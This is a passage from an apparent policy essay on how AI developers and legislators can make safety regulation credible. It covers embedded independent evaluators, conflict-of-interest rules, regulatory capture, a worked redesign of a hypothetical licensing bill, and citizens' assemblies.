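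| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Gujarat's reformed audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays for the work | METR takes no fee from AI companies | Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI | A central pool |
| What the public can learn | METR's conclusions, with some redactions | Findings on released models, with some redactions | Audits went to the regulator |
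| Second check by others | None announced | None announced | A fifth of measurements |

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations in the programme seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards existed yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

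These agreements let evaluators disclose the limits on their work, which is a small concession for the developer and very informative for the public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), about a four-month project at OpenAI, says that its team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will publish which of its requests for access OpenAI refused. A reader who knows that an evaluator received only four of the ten things it asked for can judge how much to trust a report that found no problems.

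The weakest point of embedding evaluators such as METR in an AI company is that the company can dismiss them. The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a supervisor's right to enter a bank comes from the law. METR can still embarrass a company that dismisses it, and it has published findings that a company might not welcome. NPR reports that a November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development led to calls for new regulation.

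Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture but has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic's stated preference is a good reason to make the arrangement temporary.

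The same day, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published a stricter standard. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators that no AI company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with the company, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. It also requires that evaluators have editorial control, access like that of senior staff, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Accenture would struggle to meet the condition about other business, because it and Anthropic set up a joint group in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's clients.

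Some signatories run evaluation organisations and would gain work if companies accepted these terms for inspections. But the signatories also include people with very different views of the danger, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who fears human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts such forecasts.

A law could copy most of the Gujarat system by charging every large developer a levy, having a public body assign evaluators, and paying universities to repeat some of the tests. A levy of 0.3% on annual revenue of $65 billion, the rate Anthropic had reached by August, would raise $195 million a year, about what Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation capacity each year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need time to learn a client's affairs, as AI evaluators would.

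Back-checks are harder to copy for AI. They work for chimneys because two laboratories can measure the same one, but nobody can yet measure whether a future model will escape human control. Universities could repeat a test of whether a model helps to design a weapon, or check whether a company kept its promises. However, they could not grade a forecast within ten days, so pay for accuracy would have to depend on findings that others can reproduce.

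### Finding evaluators without industry ties

Random assignment needs enough evaluators to choose from. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked at the plants. Bak-Coleman (2026) reports in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, many of which share funders and former colleagues with each other and with AI companies. For example, one METR board member had also been a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman does not show that these connections changed any evaluator's findings, but he argues that public trust depends on how the whole structure looks to outsiders.

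Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR considers whether a reasonable outsider would "have materially less trust in the assessment" if it published a staff member's ties in full. This is a good test, but METR applies it to itself. An outside panel that included some of METR's critics would give a more believable answer.

Stricter rules on ties to AI companies would further shrink the supply of evaluators. Gyges points out that accounting rules would disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people he audited. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. If half of all qualified people have such ties, a complete ban would halve the number of available evaluators as demand for them rises.

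Evaluators could separate the tasks that need inside knowledge from those that don't. A former OpenAI engineer may be the best person to find a hidden flaw in a training process, but someone from aviation safety or financial auditing can check whether the team recorded every failed test and whether a manager changed the conclusion. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the back-checks had the necessary skill but could not compete for the audits.

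OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods would address Karpf's worry that an evaluator will eventually want a job at the company. But an evaluator who could earn $500,000 more at a developer gives up that amount for each year of waiting, so a public body that wants experienced people may have to pay them more.

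### What the text of a rule can settle

Critics of a proposed rule often say that industry has captured it, without showing what would be better. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued that a critic should say what the public interest requires, show that the rule departs from it in industry's favour, and show that industry intended this. They also distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a new one, from weak capture, where industry has made a rule worse but it still does more good than harm. If an AI law were only weakly captured, it would be better to amend it than to repeal it.

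Carpenter and Moss also described "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that restrain it. A clause that prevents one kind of capture can make the other easier. Exempting small companies protects competition, for instance, but an industry could use the same argument to exempt nearly everyone.

**Thresholds.** An exemption for small developers answers the charge that a rule would put them out of business. But a small company may build a dangerous model, as Newsom objected when he vetoed SB 1047. A threshold based on training costs also exempts increasingly capable models as training becomes cheaper. In addition to the threshold, a law could apply the full rules to any model that showed a dangerous ability in a free government screening. Taxpayers would pay for the screening, and officials would have to find the models to screen.

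A company that proposes a rule that would burden it more than its rivals gives better evidence of sincerity than one that proposes tests it already runs. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, in criticizing Anthropic, noted that Claude leads 26% of AI development tasks. Limits on automated AI research could therefore be expensive for Anthropic. But if the company is ahead of its competitors, the same limits might preserve its lead. Legislators would need each developer's figures to know which effect is larger.

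**Published tests.** If a law names its tests, start-ups can see what they must pass, and outsiders can check whether the tests measure anything useful. But developers can train models to pass a test they have seen. Examination boards deal with this by publishing past exams and keeping the next one secret, and a regulator could do the same.

A law that expires after five years limits the damage if its critics were right, but it also lets the industry end a good rule by delaying the vote to renew it. A law that continues until the legislature changes it avoids that problem, but a bad rule can then stay in force because the legislature fails to act. A middle course is to keep the main duties in force but make exemptions and special permissions expire, so that their beneficiaries have to argue for them again.

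**Limits on preemption.** If federal law sets only a minimum, a company can't use a weak national rule to escape a strong state one. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, only 16% of likely voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Another 50% would let states act until Congress passes a law, and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. The 50% may well accept a federal law that replaces state rules, so the survey shows more opposition to blocking state rules without replacing them than to preemption in general. With only a federal minimum, companies may face many different state laws. Congress could reduce that burden by requiring states to accept the results of federal tests while leaving them free to add other duties.

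Even a carefully written law leaves officials with choices to make. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz examines people whose job is to argue for insurance customers before regulators. An AI agency could have similar advocates for the public and for small developers, with a right to see proposed tests and publish objections. Their budget would need protection from cuts by governments that disliked their work.

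### Conduct before and during the campaign

A company can also make its proposal more believable by accepting a limit before any law requires it. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do this in September. Anthropic partly met that challenge by inviting METR in without waiting for its rivals or for Congress.

Such promises are only as reliable as the company's reasons to keep them. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally, saying the company needed flexibility. Amodei has also written that Anthropic can improve the industry's conduct much more effectively if it stays at the frontier. If so, a promise will be hardest for the company to keep when keeping it would let a competitor get ahead, which is when the promise matters most.

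A developer can reduce this problem by making a limit conditional on rivals accepting it too. It might promise to pause a certain kind of training if two named rivals did the same, with outsiders verifying that all three had paused. The developer would give up much less than by stopping alone, but the promise means little if it expects the rivals to refuse. It can also make withdrawal expensive. A company that put $500 million into a fund, and lost the money if it dismissed its evaluator within three years, would give the public more to rely on than a promise in a blog post.

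A company that proposes an AI safety law should say what it expects to gain. Naming a commercial benefit alongside a public one did well in both the Dutch and the Norwegian experiments, although neither tested AI companies. An estimate is more useful than a general admission because critics can check it. For example, the company could say, "This law would cost us $30 million a year, and might close competitors that now earn $100 million." The company could still choose a low estimate, so a legislature's own analysts should review it. Advocacy groups can similarly list their donors and the size of each gift. Critics will use the list against them, but would probably find the donors anyway.

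Publishing drafts lets critics argue about clauses instead of guessing at intentions. If Anthropic had published the text of its federal bill itself, it could have received outsiders' corrections earlier without looking secretive. A company should also publish the changes it asks legislators to make, because a public endorsement can hide private requests to weaken a bill. But if only letters and drafts are public, lobbyists may make more of their requests by telephone.

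The most persuasive supporters of a rule are people who expect to lose by it. If an association of start-ups that would lose by a rule endorses it, a listener's confidence in the rule should rise to 86%, based on the figures used earlier for such an advocate. If a large developer that gains from most rules then adds its name, her confidence rises only to 89%. The developer would therefore do better to win over the start-ups than to explain its own motives.

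Sponsors with opposing interests can still agree on a proposal that benefits them but harms the public. A large developer, for example, might accept a complete exemption for start-ups in exchange for immunity from lawsuits. A coalition is more reassuring if it includes groups that an accident would hurt, such as insurers or hospital associations, as well as competing businesses.

### Citizens' assemblies and public consultation

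All of these methods leave the drafting to people with a stake in the result. A citizens' assembly gives part of the work to randomly chosen members of the public, who hear from experts on several sides, discuss the question for days or weeks and make recommendations. Few of them have a career or investment that depends on the answer, and lobbyists can't know before the selection whom to approach.

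Voters seem to want some public role in decisions about AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which supporters of both parties wanted the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. The poll was commissioned by a new organisation that Alex Bores had launched. Respondents ranked AI last of 13 issues, so they may want a say but not want to spend several weekends on it.

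The best evidence that an assembly can make a proposal more credible comes from outside AI. In 2004, an assembly of 160 randomly selected residents of British Columbia, Canada, designed a new voting system for the province. In a referendum the next year, 57.7% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% it needed. The political scientist Fred Cutler and his colleagues found that voters who knew that ordinary citizens had designed the system were more likely to vote for it. This is a correlation, and better-informed voters may have differed in other ways. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39% supported the system, so any credibility it had gained didn't last.

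Experience with AI has been more modest. In 2019, two British citizens' juries of 18 people each, neither with the power to make rules, considered whether an AI system should be more accurate or better able to explain its decisions. They preferred accuracy in medical cases, such as diagnosing strokes, but gave explanations more weight in recruitment and criminal justice. These distinctions are some evidence that ordinary people can deal with a technical trade-off.

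In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. A model trained on the results showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to those of its Claude 3 models. The company itself decided which of the public's ideas to use. An assembly on AI law would be more convincing if a legislature ran it, if opponents helped to choose the expert witnesses, and if officials had to explain in public why they rejected a recommendation.

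An open consultation is cheaper but favours people who can afford to take part. More than 1,000 participants contributed to the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, and 13 independent experts led the drafting. The companies that make the models also had separate workshops with those experts. Campaign groups called this privileged access, but Meta refused to sign the code, so the workshops did not give every company what it wanted. The drafters needed technical information from the companies, but they could have published records of the meetings.

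Mass participation can also be fake. When the American telecommunications regulator asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fabricated. AI systems can now write millions of different comments at almost no cost, which makes a small, randomly chosen group of people more useful than a large number of comments.

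### When safeguards weaken a rule or merely decorate it

People who fear a catastrophe may object that trying to reassure sceptics makes a rule worse. Every exemption leaves some models unexamined, every consultation takes months, and every new sponsor may want something removed. If officials find that a model could help someone design a biological weapon, they may not have time to wait for a review panel.

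The objection is strong against safeguards that must operate before an emergency order takes effect, but much weaker against those that operate afterwards. A court can review an order while the model stays offline, as Mowshowitz proposed in response to Anthropic's draft. Levies and public test results don't delay an order. Legislators should therefore ask whether each safeguard would stop officials from acting on good evidence or only make them account for the action later.

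People who distrust AI companies have the opposite complaint, that such features may be only for show. Gujarat's old audit scheme had certificates, rotation and penalties, but auditors routinely falsified their readings. Olson cites Meta's Oversight Board as an example of "largely toothless" self-regulation in technology. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo sells its expertise in such work, so its warning about how the work could fail deserves some trust.

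The quickest way to tell whether a safety assessment is only for show is to check what happens after a bad report. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear arrangements for taking a serious concern to someone who can act on it. Under a voluntary scheme, that person usually works for the company or sits on its board. Publication delays also need care. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is sensible for a security hole, which criminals could use, but harder to justify for a finding that the company has broken a promise.

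### A licensing bill, revised clause by clause

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue drafts a federal licensing bill for AI. Each clause of this hypothetical bill resembles one that critics have objected to in AI or another industry.

| Subject | What the developer's draft says | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Anyone who trains a model for more than $10 million | Fewer small competitors |
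| Fee | $5 million a year for every licence | A cost it can afford more easily than a start-up |
| Evaluators | Each applicant hires its own | A friendly inspector |
| Standards | A council of leading developers writes the tests | Tests that it already passes |
| Existing models | They receive licences automatically | No inspection of its current products |
| Liability | A licence protects its holder from lawsuits | Protection worth more than the fee |
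| Agreements | Licensed companies may agree to limit the pace of development | A chance to preserve its lead |
| State laws | The act overrides all state laws on AI safety | Escape from stricter rules |

A legislator who thinks licensing could prevent serious harm can keep the bill and revise each clause so that it serves that purpose even if the developer's motives are bad.

| Subject | Revised clause | Suspicion it answers | Suspicion that remains |
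|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Developers with over $500 million in revenue, and any model that fails a free government screening | The bill would shut out start-ups | Growing companies may fear the threshold |
| Fee | 0.3% of revenue | Costs fall hardest on small companies | Large developers may raise prices to recover it |
| Evaluators | The agency assigns them for three years, pays them from the fees, and has universities repeat a fifth of the tests | Developers buy lenient reports | Evaluators may want jobs in the industry |
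| Standards | The agency writes them, publishes all advice from companies, and funds an advocate for small developers | The drafter writes its rivals' rules | Officials may still depend on company experts |
| Existing models | They have twelve months to qualify | The law protects current leaders | Leaders have more staff to prepare applications |
| Liability | A licence is no defence in court | The bill is a shield against lawsuits | Companies may cite it to persuade a jury |
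| Agreements | The agency must approve and publish them, and each expires after six months | Safety talks hide a cartel | Any slowdown may still help whoever is ahead |
| State laws | The act sets a minimum, and states accept federal test results | A weak federal law replaces strong state ones | Companies may lobby to lower the minimum later |

Under the revised bill, the developer would pay a fee of $60 million a year instead of $5 million and would lose its immunity from lawsuits. A start-up below the threshold would pay nothing unless its model failed the screening. The developer would probably still benefit, because a licence may impress business customers and any licensing system makes it harder for a new company to challenge the leaders. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, that would be weak capture at most, provided the tests prevent enough harm to justify their cost.

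Two suspicions would remain however these clauses were redrafted. A licensing bill won't reassure a critic who thinks that talk of danger is advertising, because the developer may want the publicity as much as the law. Someone who thinks warnings about extinction distract from present harms will ask why the bill doesn't deal with fraud or surveillance. A legislator could add duties to report such harms, but should do so only if those duties are useful, not to prove that the sponsor is sincere.

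If the bill requires a licence to release open-weight models, it will help companies that sell access to closed ones, but if it exempts open models, a developer can avoid the law by publishing a dangerous model that nobody can recall. The screening test is a compromise that would let most open models through, but its value depends on whether officials can recognise the dangerous ones. Developers of open models would have reason to distrust a test that closed developers helped to design, so they should have a right to run it themselves and publish the results.

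The legislator can then ask the developer to endorse the revised bill. If it agrees, it will have supported a law that charges it twelve times as much in fees and protects it less. If it objects, she will learn more about its motives from the clauses it wants restored than from its speeches, though it may have found a real mistake. She should ask the agency's engineers and at least one start-up to review each objection before deciding whether it identifies a real mistake.
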